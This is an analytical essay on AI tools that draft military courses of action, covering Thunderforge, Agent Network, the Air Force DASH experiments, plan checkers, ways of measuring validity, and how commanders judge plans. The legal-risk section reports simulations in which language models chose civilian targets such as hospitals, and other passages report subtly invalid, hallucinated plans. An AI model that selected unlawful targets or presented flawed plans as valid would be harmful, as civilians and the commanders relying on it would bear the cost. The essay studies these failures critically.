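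Other programs map enemy positions. They begin with the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, and fit it to the terrain. As reports come in, a generative model estimates where unseen units are likely to be. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines.

The system then generates several courses of action and war-games each against the enemy's most likely plan. The commander sees each course of action with its estimated chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and an explanation of where it gains or loses its advantage.

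Park and colleagues did not build or test this system, and they leave simulation tests to future work. Some parts exist elsewhere, including layered terrain maps and the rule-based simulations that staffs use for war games. Park and colleagues also write that current AI can generate all possible courses of action once it has the right data. This cannot be literally true, since even the ten platoons in the Swedish program have billions of possible placements.

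In a chain of programs, mistakes pass from each step to the next. Park and colleagues warn that a poor mission analysis leads to flawed plans. If each of four steps were right nine times out of ten, and mistakes were independent, about a third of the plans would contain at least one mistake. The dashed lines are a sensible precaution because they show the commander which enemy units are guesses. But if the war game treats those guesses as real units, the estimated chance of success will not reflect that uncertainty.

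European work is mostly exploratory. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, how armies could use such models. When they repeated a conversation on another day, they got different suggestions for no apparent reason. If a planning system varied in this way, two headquarters could enter the same order and get different plans, and investigators might be unable to reproduce a plan that went wrong.

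Copilot also generated the claim that delays make language models unsuitable for real-time use. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, and this one now looks outdated because the U.S. Air Force has reported experiments in which AI produced options in tens of seconds. Johansson and Riihonen also mention a NATO research group that is evaluating military uses of commercial models, including the risks of hallucination and political bias. *Beyond Linear Planning*, written from a Finnish perspective, presents a concept, rather than a working system, in which AI agents help shape strategy alongside human planners.

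Gallitelli cites a report that a Russian military research institute is developing a command system that analyzes intelligence and generates battle plans. Park and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it hard to judge how far any country has progressed.

### Thunderforge and Agent Network

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, chose Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents with a software platform from Anduril and language models from Microsoft, and its first users were to be the U.S. commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. An agent here is a program built around a language model that can carry out a series of steps and use other software.

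Thunderforge plans at a much higher level than COA-GPT. MeriTalk lists developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theater among the system's uses. Much of its work is criticizing plans rather than drafting them. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes an IEEE Spectrum article, describes several agents that examine a war plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses the human planners may have missed. The Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage. If the criticism is good, it could help with the war-gaming that many headquarters skip.

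The best-known figure about Thunderforge is a 36 percent cut in planning time, which Scale AI, the company that sells it, advertises in a sponsored page titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Breaking Defense material about the same Scale AI eBook, gives a narrower version. It says an unnamed defense research organization found that teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. No government source appears to have confirmed this.

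Mission analysis is only one of the seven steps in the Army's process. If it took 12 hours of a 48-hour planning period, a 36 percent reduction would save a little over four hours, or 9 percent of the total. That would still be valuable. The number of teams that took part and how the judges measured quality would also matter.

Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 students did mission analysis with standard methods and very little AI, while two students built AI agents to do it. The article presents the findings as a way to speed up mission analysis, but the teams also differed in size, and 14 people need more time than two to coordinate. A fairer test would have included a team of two without agents.

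Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is meant for decisions during operations. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. Palantir, one of the contractors, makes the Maven Smart System, which already helps operators compare ways to strike a target, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. The Department of War states that Agent Network will not select or strike targets on its own. It also promises testing throughout development and fielding, but the announcement includes no test results.

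Generating options in seconds is useful only if generation was the slow step. If an officer needs ten minutes to check an option, cutting the computing time from a minute to five seconds saves less than a tenth of the total time.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports further doubts from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so it is bound to make things up when a task needs more. This is a good reason not to have a language model schedule 500 actions by itself, but a weaker argument against agents, because an agent can pass the scheduling to a program designed for it and then explain the result.

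A defense intelligence security official told Defense One that so many offices are building agents that it will be nearly impossible to govern them all. This could be a problem for a commander, since one option may depend on several agents. If one of them misreads a report about a bridge, the option may show no sign of the error.

Other commands are buying similar tools. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports a contract with U.S. Special Operations Command for a prototype to support joint campaigns.

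### What a separate checker can and cannot do

Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI-generated plans in one Air Force experiment would not have worked. A checker restores part of the assurance that a search program offers. If the system displays only plans that pass, every displayed plan obeys the checker's rules, as long as the checker's data are correct.

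This is practical because checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. For the four aircraft, the checker only has to subtract flying times from fuel and count the places at each field. It can be a short program that engineers test thoroughly, and it works the same way whichever language model wrote the plan.

A checker does not guarantee that the model will find a valid plan. If each draft had a 70 percent chance of passing and the drafts were independent, at least one of three would pass about 97 percent of the time. In practice, a model that misinterprets the order may make the same mistake in all three. If field Y closed, no draft could pass. The search program would prove this, but the language model could keep producing drafts until A ran out of fuel. The system therefore needs a limit on the number of drafts.

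The made-up examples below show which mistakes a checker can catch.

| Mistake in the draft | Can a checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| The plan uses a battalion that belongs to another division. | Yes, with a current list of units. |
| Three aircraft go to a field with two places. | Yes, with the number of free places. |
| A column crosses a bridge that collapsed an hour ago. | Only if someone has reported it and updated the data. |
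| The route passes a hospital that the commander wants to avoid. | Only if someone has made this a rule. |
| The force takes a hill, but the commander needed the road behind it open. | Usually not, unless someone has turned the intent into a condition that a program can test. |
| The plan assumes that the enemy will stay in place. | No, although a simulator can test some other enemy responses. |

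Fixing one mistake can cause another. Suppose a plan has a brigade advance 200 km to a bridge with only enough fuel for 120 km. The checker reports the shortage, and the model shortens the advance to 120 km. The new draft passes the fuel check, but the brigade no longer reaches the bridge. To prevent this, the checker would also need a rule that the brigade must reach the bridge, and the model must not be able to change that rule.

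Another weak point is the step from prose to labeled fields. The overview might describe a feint in the north while the commands send most of the force there. The checker tests the commands, but a hurried commander may read only the overview. Drawing the map directly from the commands helps the commander see what the units would do.

A second language model could compare the plan with the commander's intent, a check that ordinary rules handle badly. This may catch many mistakes, especially if the second model starts from the original order instead of the first model's summary. But the second model can hallucinate, and two copies of the same model are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. Its approval is therefore some evidence that the plan fits the intent, but doesn't prove it.

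The same problem can affect simulations. According to *Media Monitor*, specialists traditionally need weeks to program a simulation scenario, while AI agents can do it in hours. That would remove much of the work that made search and simulation too slow for a new mission. But if the agents build the scenario from a misreading of the order, a plan with the same error could succeed in every simulated battle. Someone who knows the order has to check both the scenario and the plan.

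## When a generated plan counts as valid, and how often it does

Accounts of AI planning experiments often report the share of plans judged valid, such as 97 percent. That figure means little unless the reader knows which of four standards the judges applied: whether the plan can be carried out, serves the commander's intent, is lawful, or still works after the opponent responds.

### Four standards

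Suppose a column of enemy tanks is driving toward a port. The commander wants to keep the port open so ships can unload there tomorrow and trucks can take the supplies inland. A planning system offers five options.

The first plan sends aircraft to bomb the column with heat-seeking weapons. The plan is not executable because the sensors cannot detect heat through the overcast sky.

The second plan destroys the only bridge between the column and the port. Aircraft could do this within the hour, and it would stop the tanks. But tomorrow's supply trucks need the same bridge, so the plan defeats the commander's intent.

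The third plan is to bomb the column as it passes through a crowded market town. This would stop the tanks and spare the port and the bridge. But the law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and here they could wait until the column is back on the open road.

The fourth option sets an ambush on that open road. It is executable and lawful, and it serves the commander's intent, but it works only if the column stays on the road. If enemy scouts spot the ambush, the tanks can take a farm track two kilometers to the south. The fifth option adds a reserve that covers the track, so it would still work if the tanks went that way, though a further enemy response might defeat it.

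Of the Army's five tests, feasibility roughly matches the first standard, and suitability combines intent and law. None of the five directly covers what the enemy will do, so staffs examine that in the war game.

The standards also need different kinds of checking. A program can often determine whether a plan is executable, but usually not whether it serves the commander's intent. Whether a plan is legal depends on facts that change, such as when the market closes. Robustness is a matter of degree, since the enemy can respond to every countermove with another.

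The share of valid plans therefore tends to fall as judges apply more standards. If a system's plans met each of the four standards 95 percent of the time and failures were independent, about 81 percent of the plans would meet all four.

### The DASH experiments

The best-known figures come from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces in combat. Most of the published results come from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for an Air Force wing involved in the series, and from interviews with the officers in charge. These results are summary figures from an organization with an interest in the outcome.

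**DASH-1** took place in April 2025. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the task as finding which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable", either against a target or to rescue or resupply someone. These criteria are close to three of the four standards but omit the enemy's response. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, they decided in about a seventh of the time, and it generated three times as many valid solutions.

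Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* presents this as more solutions with no loss in quality, because the software's errors were "on par with human error". If that refers to the error rate, the software also produced three times as many faulty solutions, which someone has to find. The battle managers had also just practiced on the first scenario, which may explain some of the gain in speed.

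**DASH-2**, in July 2025, covered the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system for a target. According to Major General Robert Claude, as reported by Freedberg, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the ten would not have worked.

The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. An officer skimming the plan might miss the problem because the weapon and target are both real. Freedberg notes that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Claude attributed the errors partly to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every check.

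The official account is more favorable: according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

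If that estimate is right, at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations had the same cause. Errors with a shared cause occur together, so a tool that ignores cloud will get every option with an infrared weapon wrong on an overcast day. Ten options may then offer little more protection than one. Nobody will notice the fault on a clear day, but a shared cause is easy to fix once somebody finds it.

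The 70 percent is presumably an average over everything the tool recommended. Battle managers received ranked lists and would mostly look at the top few entries, which could be better or worse than the average. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on firsthand observation of the event, adds that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. Developers also struggled to combine data from different sources.

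**DASH-3** was under way by September 2025, and this time the tools had to produce whole sequences of actions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* lists problems such as an air strike, a disabled Navy ship adrift, and aircraft that needed somewhere to land because their home base was damaged. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 percent.

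Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team leading the series, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and allowed one hour. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Because the real command networks and weapons data are classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, and under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The 48 percent therefore comes from people working under stress with unfamiliar problems and data, and a staff doing its usual work would probably do better.

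The 97 percent also came from favorable conditions. The company behind the best tool had prepared the whole briefing package in advance, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real operation, someone would have to do this as reports came in, which would add to the planning time.

Seven teams took part, but the Air Force published a validity figure only for the best tool, and picking the best of seven inflates the result. For example, if all seven tools had a true validity rate of 90 percent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 97 percent by chance alone. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the judges actually scored.

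They also do not define "viable" or "tactically valid". Ohlund said that the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes, which mostly concern whether a plan can be carried out. Henley adds that the plans were meant to align with the commander's intent. Neither account mentions a legal review or a test against an enemy who adapts.

DASH-3 may not have tested the mistake that DASH-2 exposed. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organizers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes it as a key one. Ohlund also said the team observed no hallucinations. That is encouraging, but a plan that sends an infrared weapon into cloud would not count as one, because the weapon and the target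 both exist.

The gap between 97 and 48 percent is still wide enough to suggest that well-prepared software can keep track of fuel, routes and weapons data much better than people who have an hour and an unfamiliar problem. It does not show that the plans were ready to use. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as about "80% solutions" that gave the operators a good foundation.

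In May 2026, the Air Force made the task harder by linking the functions from the first three rounds, so that one tool proposed actions, another chose weapons and a third built the full course of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment. A week later, with the software, the crew completed five or six in about the same time. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous successes. Neither article gives a validity rate, which would be especially useful for linked tools because each can pass its mistakes to the next.

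Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that in another round in July, the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios and the experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what an opponent does. Both changes move the series closer to testing the legal standard and the opponent's response. Henley gives no validity figures for this round either.

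### What checking costs

This example uses made-up checking times and error rates to show how much checking changes the results. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check a plan. Checking the ten plans from DASH-2 would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write three. With checking included, the software would produce ten plans in about 20 minutes and the staff would produce three in 22, so the software's advantage in plans per minute would fall from 400-fold to less than fourfold. Checking 300 options for a single problem would take ten hours.

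An officer who needs only one workable plan can stop at the first one that passes. If 70 percent of plans are valid and the officer recognizes every flaw, this takes about three minutes on average. However, the officer then does not get to compare options, and finding a valid plan takes longer when the plans share a fault.

Officers will also miss some flaws. If an officer passes every valid plan but also passes half of the flawed ones, the chance that a passed plan is valid depends heavily on the share of plans that were valid to begin with.

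| Valid before checking | Plans that pass, out of 100 | Flawed plans among them | Flawed share of passed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98.5 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 70% | 85 | 15 | 18% |
| 48% | 74 | 26 | 35% |

The officer is equally careful in every row. With the best DASH-3 tool, about one in 66 approved plans would be flawed. If a tool's validity fell to the human rate of 48 percent, perhaps because nobody had prepared the data, more than one in three approved plans would be flawed, but the screen would still show them as "approved".

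Fixing the software can reduce the number of flawed plans approved more than careful reading can. If an officer catches half of the flawed plans, raising validity from 70 to 90 percent, as the single change in DASH-2 might have done, cuts the flawed share of approved plans from 18 to 5 percent. The officer would have to catch about seven of every eight flawed plans to achieve the same cut by checking alone.

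Officers may catch fewer than the assumed half of flawed plans when the errors are subtle. If they missed three-quarters of them, 24 percent of approved plans would be flawed at 70 percent validity. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it oneself, could raise that share further.

### Legal and moral risk

A plan can pass every fuel and weapons check and still be unlawful. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied how often language models choose unlawful targets in simulated wars. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, all much weaker than today's best.

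In each simulation, one model played six unnamed nations in a 14-turn air conflict. Every turn, each nation wrote its reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to military strikes. A language model then summarized the events before the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for 90 in total.

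Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets, such as a railway station, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Choosing a civilian target violates the principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on military objectives. Dual-use targets serve both soldiers and civilians, and striking them can be lawful, depending on how the site is used and how much harm is likely. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three historical attacks. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

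All three models attacked civilian targets.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to attack a civilian target at least once, while the difference between those two could be chance. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes. Average expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

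A high validity rate per plan can mislead. With three actions per turn over 14 turns, six nations can take up to 252 actions. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulated war, about 1.4 percent of that maximum. Nearly 99 percent of its possible actions therefore avoided civilian targets, which sounds better than the result for DASH-3's best tool. Yet two-thirds of its simulated wars included at least one such strike. A headquarters that approved hundreds of AI-drafted actions during a campaign would face the same problem, because even a low error rate per action can make at least one error likely.

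The rates themselves do not carry over to planning tools. The models played governments at war and picked from a fixed menu, while a planning tool drafts options for a commander who has rules of engagement and legal advisers. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. But a program that picked 252 actions at random would have hit civilian targets about 42 times per simulation, so even LLaMA mostly avoided those targets. The study also had no human comparison group.

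Language models differ in how often they propose unlawful actions, so that rate could change each time researchers put a newer model into COA-GPT. The Army would therefore have to repeat any legal tests after each change.

Those tests should cover more than refusals. Drinkall describes earlier work by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. A model could refuse an order to bomb a hospital and still choose a poor target when nobody has suggested one. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models in deliberately extreme military scenarios to find blind spots in how they apply international law. This is a good way to discover failures, but the failure rate in extreme cases is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary planning.

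### Plans with no correct answer

A validity rate requires judges to sort plans into valid and invalid. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is usually the wrong approach at the operational level, where whole campaigns are planned. They say that there is no correct or incorrect way to frame such complex problems, and that plans are only better or worse, which people can judge only in retrospect. They therefore want planners to aim for usefulness instead of accuracy. In their view, a plan should be logically sound and compelling, and AI is worth having if it stimulates planners' thinking and improves what people and software produce together.

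For example, in their research for the UK's defense laboratory, two former military planners worked through the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily with the help of a program built on a language model. When the planners raised an issue, the program identified the parties with an interest in it and described how each saw it. This took 10 to 15 minutes, and the planners continued their discussion in the meantime. The program was meant to make the planners consider reactions they might have overlooked, so the researchers looked for benefits by watching the planners and talking with them. An answer key would have been little help in judging the result. But both planners were on the research team, so their opinions are weak evidence that other staffs would benefit.

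The argument is convincing for the choice of aims. No calculation could have proved in June 1944 that taking Cherbourg was the correct next step. But a campaign plan also depends on many claims that are true or false. If a plan needs 10,000 tons of supplies a day from a port that can handle 5,000, it will fail however sensible its aims are. A validity rate can measure how often plans meet such minimum conditions, including the legal ones. Beyond those conditions, it mostly measures the judges' opinions, so a panel that accepted more risk would report a higher rate for the same plans.

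A tactical plan can also be useful without being valid. The "80% solutions" that Nguyen described might fail a strict test and still save a battle manager ten minutes. Conversely, ten valid plans would be little more useful than one if they were too similar to pass the Army's test of distinguishability.

Usefulness also has a weakness as a standard, because judges who reward compelling plans may reward a language model's confident mistakes. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, gives no points for good writing. It grades plans on what the planning brief determines, gives more weight to serious errors, and fails a plan outright for some errors. This is more informative than a simple percentage of valid plans, which would count a plan that misspells a place name the same as one that attacks a hospital.

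*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 50 template scenarios, warns that its quality score, doctrinal checklist and war-game test may reward plans that experts would reject.

A more direct way to measure usefulness is to give the software to some staffs and not others, and have judges grade the final plans without knowing which staffs had it. The blind test of CADET came close, but it compared finished documents and covered only the detailed part of each plan. Such trials are expensive, and each result applies only to the people and software tested, since a tool that helps an inexperienced staff may slow down an expert one.

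The Air Force is moving toward problems of this kind. Ohlund said participants in the July 2026 round had to weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". For these problems, a commander would learn more from a short list of what had been checked than from a single percentage. The list could show that a plan's fuel and routes had passed, that a lawyer had not yet reviewed it, and that it had worked against two enemy responses and failed against a third.

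## How commanders judge a plan they did not make

A commander must still decide whether to use a plan that has passed every check. Staffs help by scoring the options in a table and playing them out against an imagined enemy. Commanders who are short of time mostly picture how the plan would unfold. Judging a plan is easier for people who helped draft it, because they know what it assumes and which alternatives they tried. A commander who receives a finished plan from software has less of this knowledge.

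### Scoring the options

A decision matrix is a table of options and criteria. In one Army version, the staff ranks the options on each criterion, with 1 as the best, then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each option. The option with the lowest total ranks first. In this made-up example, a brigade can attack a town from the north, through the center or from the south.

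| Criterion | North | Center | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Losses | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of supply | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 6 | **5** | 7 |
| **Total if losses count double** | **7** | 8 | 9 |

Center ranks first if all three criteria matter equally, but North overtakes it once losses count more than 1.5 times as much as each of the others. Few commanders could say whether their own weight on losses is 1.4 or 1.6.

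Staffs can also put the extra weight in the wrong place. In an example from an article in *Army Chemical Review*, two options tie without weights, and which one wins depends on whether the staff doubles the most important criterion or the least important. The U.S. Army's own instructions for weighting criteria contained errors, which the Army corrected in an April 2016 change to *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014).

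Ranks don't show the size of a difference. Center gets a 3 for losses whether it would lose ten more soldiers than South or two hundred more. The throwaway options that Brender describes can also affect the choice between the serious ones. South comes last with either set of weights, but if the staff dropped it and ranked the other two again, North and Center would tie when losses count double.

Commanders sometimes pick an option that the staff included only as filler. In ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, the retired Marine captain John Schmitt recalls briefings in which the staff's preferred plan was always the middle one of three. Once, the battalion commander chose the wildest option, thinking it would surprise the enemy, and the battalion did poorly in the exercise.

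Software can fill in a matrix for thirty options as easily as for three. A single score, such as the expected success rate that Major Mahomes sees, may also combine several weighted criteria. The major needs to know whether a small change in the weights would have put Alpha above Bravo.

### Playing the plan through

A war game can expose problems that the matrix doesn't cover. Suppose a staff war-games the attack through the center. The intelligence officer, who plays the enemy, moves a tank company to the main crossroads. The operations officer calls for artillery, and the artillery officer points out that the guns will be on the road then. The staff can now change the timing, find another way to stop the tanks, or give up on Center.

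A commander learns from a war game why the plan is weak and what would strengthen it. The psychologist Gary Klein, Schmitt and three others add in Military Review (2004) that a war game can double as a rehearsal when time is short. However, people who have worked on a plan for hours may go easy on it. Klein and Schmitt's planning method therefore includes a "PreMortem", in which the staff assumes that the plan has failed and tries to explain why.

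Software can run thousands of war games, but a commander who sees only the share of wins misses most of what a staff would have learned. An 80 percent success rate would be more useful with a short replay of one of the losses.

A commander with only a few minutes can do something similar alone. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe how experts test an option by mental simulation, imagining carrying it out in the situation they face. They use the option if it seems to work and try to fix it if they notice a flaw. They move on to the next most plausible option only if they can't fix the first.

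### Klein's study of fire commanders

This description comes from research that Klein's company did for the U.S. Army in the 1980s. The researchers wanted to know how experienced people make decisions when they have almost no time, so they studied fire commanders, who send crews and equipment to different parts of a fire. They expected the commanders to save time by comparing only two options.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 commanders who had an average of 23 years of experience. Each commander described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over the timeline and identified the points where the commander could have acted differently.

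They found 156 such points in 32 incidents. The commanders compared options at only 18 of them (12 percent). At 127 (81 percent), they recognized the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. At the other 11, they had to work out something new. They made 78 percent of the decisions in less than a minute.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Experts who recognize a situation also know what should happen next, so they can notice when it does not. One firefighter led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. The firefighter did not know why, but ordered everyone out. Within a minute, the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. The firefighter credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the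 firefighter was reacting to the differences between this fire and an ordinary house fire.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, partly because they depend on memory and four of the incidents were more than five years old. The commanders often saw no alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers had to suggest one, sometimes an option that only a novice would consider. Counting these moments as decisions makes comparing options look rarer. The researchers also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way, and did not study whether the decisions were correct.

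But the interviewers looked for signs of comparison first, and considered other explanations only when they found none. Researchers using other methods have reached similar conclusions. Klein (2008) reports that several groups working separately found that people did not generate and compare options. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey studied British fire commanders with first-person video, which relies less on memory, and found that the commanders' decisions departed markedly from the process in official guidance.

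Klein and Schmitt turned the idea into a planning method for military staffs. The commander chooses one course of action early, and the staff spends its time testing and improving it. In a Swedish trial, division-level planning groups worked about 20 percent faster with a variant of this method than with their army's version of the full process. Their plans were also somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation. The Swedish Army later adopted a variant of it.

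At Fort Leavenworth in 2003, a brigade staff of retired and serving officers tried the method for two weeks. They estimated that it took at least 30 percent less time than the full process, though the article describes no comparison group. They also felt they tended to rush mission analysis. The PreMortem was optional, but they insisted on doing one every time, and did it earlier and earlier in the process.

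### When experience misleads

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgment goes wrong. When he and Klein examined their differences, they found they agreed on most points. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions: the environment has to be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them. House fires meet both conditions for an experienced fire commander, but a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage may not.

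A commander cannot tell whether a judgment is sound by how certain it feels. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on whether the available information fits together, even if that information is poor.

An experienced officer can judge how long a battalion will take to cross a river. The enemy's intentions are harder to judge, because an enemy who knows what a typical attack looks like can fake one. *The 7-Step Model*, a 2004 Army monograph, raises the related objection that the Army may have to fight unknown enemies with unfamiliar tactics, and that promotion regularly puts officers in positions new to them. It recommends teaching junior leaders the full process and adding Klein and Schmitt's method to doctrine.

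Commanders may compare options more often when they lack relevant experience. One of the fires in Klein's own data, at an oil pumping station, lasted about a week and was unlike anything the local commanders had faced. Commanders compared options at 8 of 22 decision points there, but at only 10 of 134 in the other incidents. Those at the oil fire also had more time and consulted each other more, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

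Another difficulty arises when every option is bad. If a commander can rescue only one of two surrounded units, even long experience will not help them find a plan that saves both. The book chapter *Decisional Conflict* argues that neither the formal planning process nor recognition-primed theory adequately explains how soldiers make such choices.

### What thirty options offer

Suppose Major Mahomes needs one minute to imagine carrying out a plan. Thirty options would take half an hour, but the major has about ten minutes. If the first option is good enough, a commander who decides as Klein describes has no reason to look at the other 29.

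The officers at Fort Leavenworth mostly wanted help picturing the battlefield, and they never asked for a tool to generate or evaluate courses of action. This is only weak evidence about what officers want today, since language models that draft plans did not exist in 2003.

Military Review also cites studies in which skilled people's first idea was usually good, and when they abandoned it for a later one, the later one tended to be worse. This may not apply to a list generated by a program, because its thirtieth option could be nearly as good as its first, and the commander may have no quick way to tell whether it is.

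A long list of options is most useful to a commander who does not recognize the situation and has no plan. It may also include a good option the commander would never have considered, and it can supply branch plans for later. To make the list manageable, software could group similar options, as the Swedish search program does, and show two or three that really differ.

A commander who already has a plan would probably benefit more from thirty attempts to defeat it than from thirty alternatives. The software could look for enemy responses that make the plan fail, or for a limit that the plan breaks, which would fit the way experts work.

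More options can also delay a decision. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* describes people who keep going over the possibilities without any new information, sometimes until it is too late to act. They know that waiting is dangerous, but they worry about the consequences of each choice. Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, found a similar pattern in emergency teams from several agencies. When the teams had no deadline and no clear common goal, they looked for redundant information instead of acting. A system that can always produce more options could encourage this, so the display should include the commander's deadline for deciding.

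### What a finished plan leaves out

Suppose a staff spends a day planning a river crossing and chooses a ford in the north. By the end, the officers know that the bridge in the south cannot carry tanks, that the plan assumes the river will stay low, and that the engineers need four hours to prepare the bank. If it starts to rain, one of them will probably realize that the river may become too deep to ford.

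If software produces the same plan, the commander may see only an arrow across the ford. He or she may not realize that the rain matters until the first tank gets stuck, and may then send the rest to the southern bridge, which the staff would have ruled out hours earlier. The firefighter in the burning house knew how the fire should have responded to the water, but a commander who is handed a finished plan may not know what to expect.

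Commanders have always judged plans that their staffs drafted. They give the staff guidance first, often see the work in progress, and can question the officers who did it. A commander can also question a language model, but its explanation may sound plausible and have little to do with how it produced the plan.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that staff officers have to "own" a plan, because they will brief it and live with its consequences. They describe a war game in July 2025 at the U.S. Army War College, with participants from a course for Army staff officers. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players did not realize this until thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it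 was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

This resembles anchoring, in which the first answer people see biases their later judgments towards it. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before asking an AI system about it. Even a rough plan on paper would give them something to compare with the system's answer. They also recommend that planners stop using AI whenever they begin to lose their understanding of the plan.

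In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. The lead facilitator thought they should have considered Taiwan, but they did not mention it and the AI did not prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as a sign that such models are by design unable to reason about unprecedented situations. One exercise with a model much weaker than today's cannot support such a broad conclusion, especially since the students also missed Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. It shows that a flawed AI plan can mislead a team of officers, but not how often this happens, or whether a flawed plan from a colleague would have misled them just as much.

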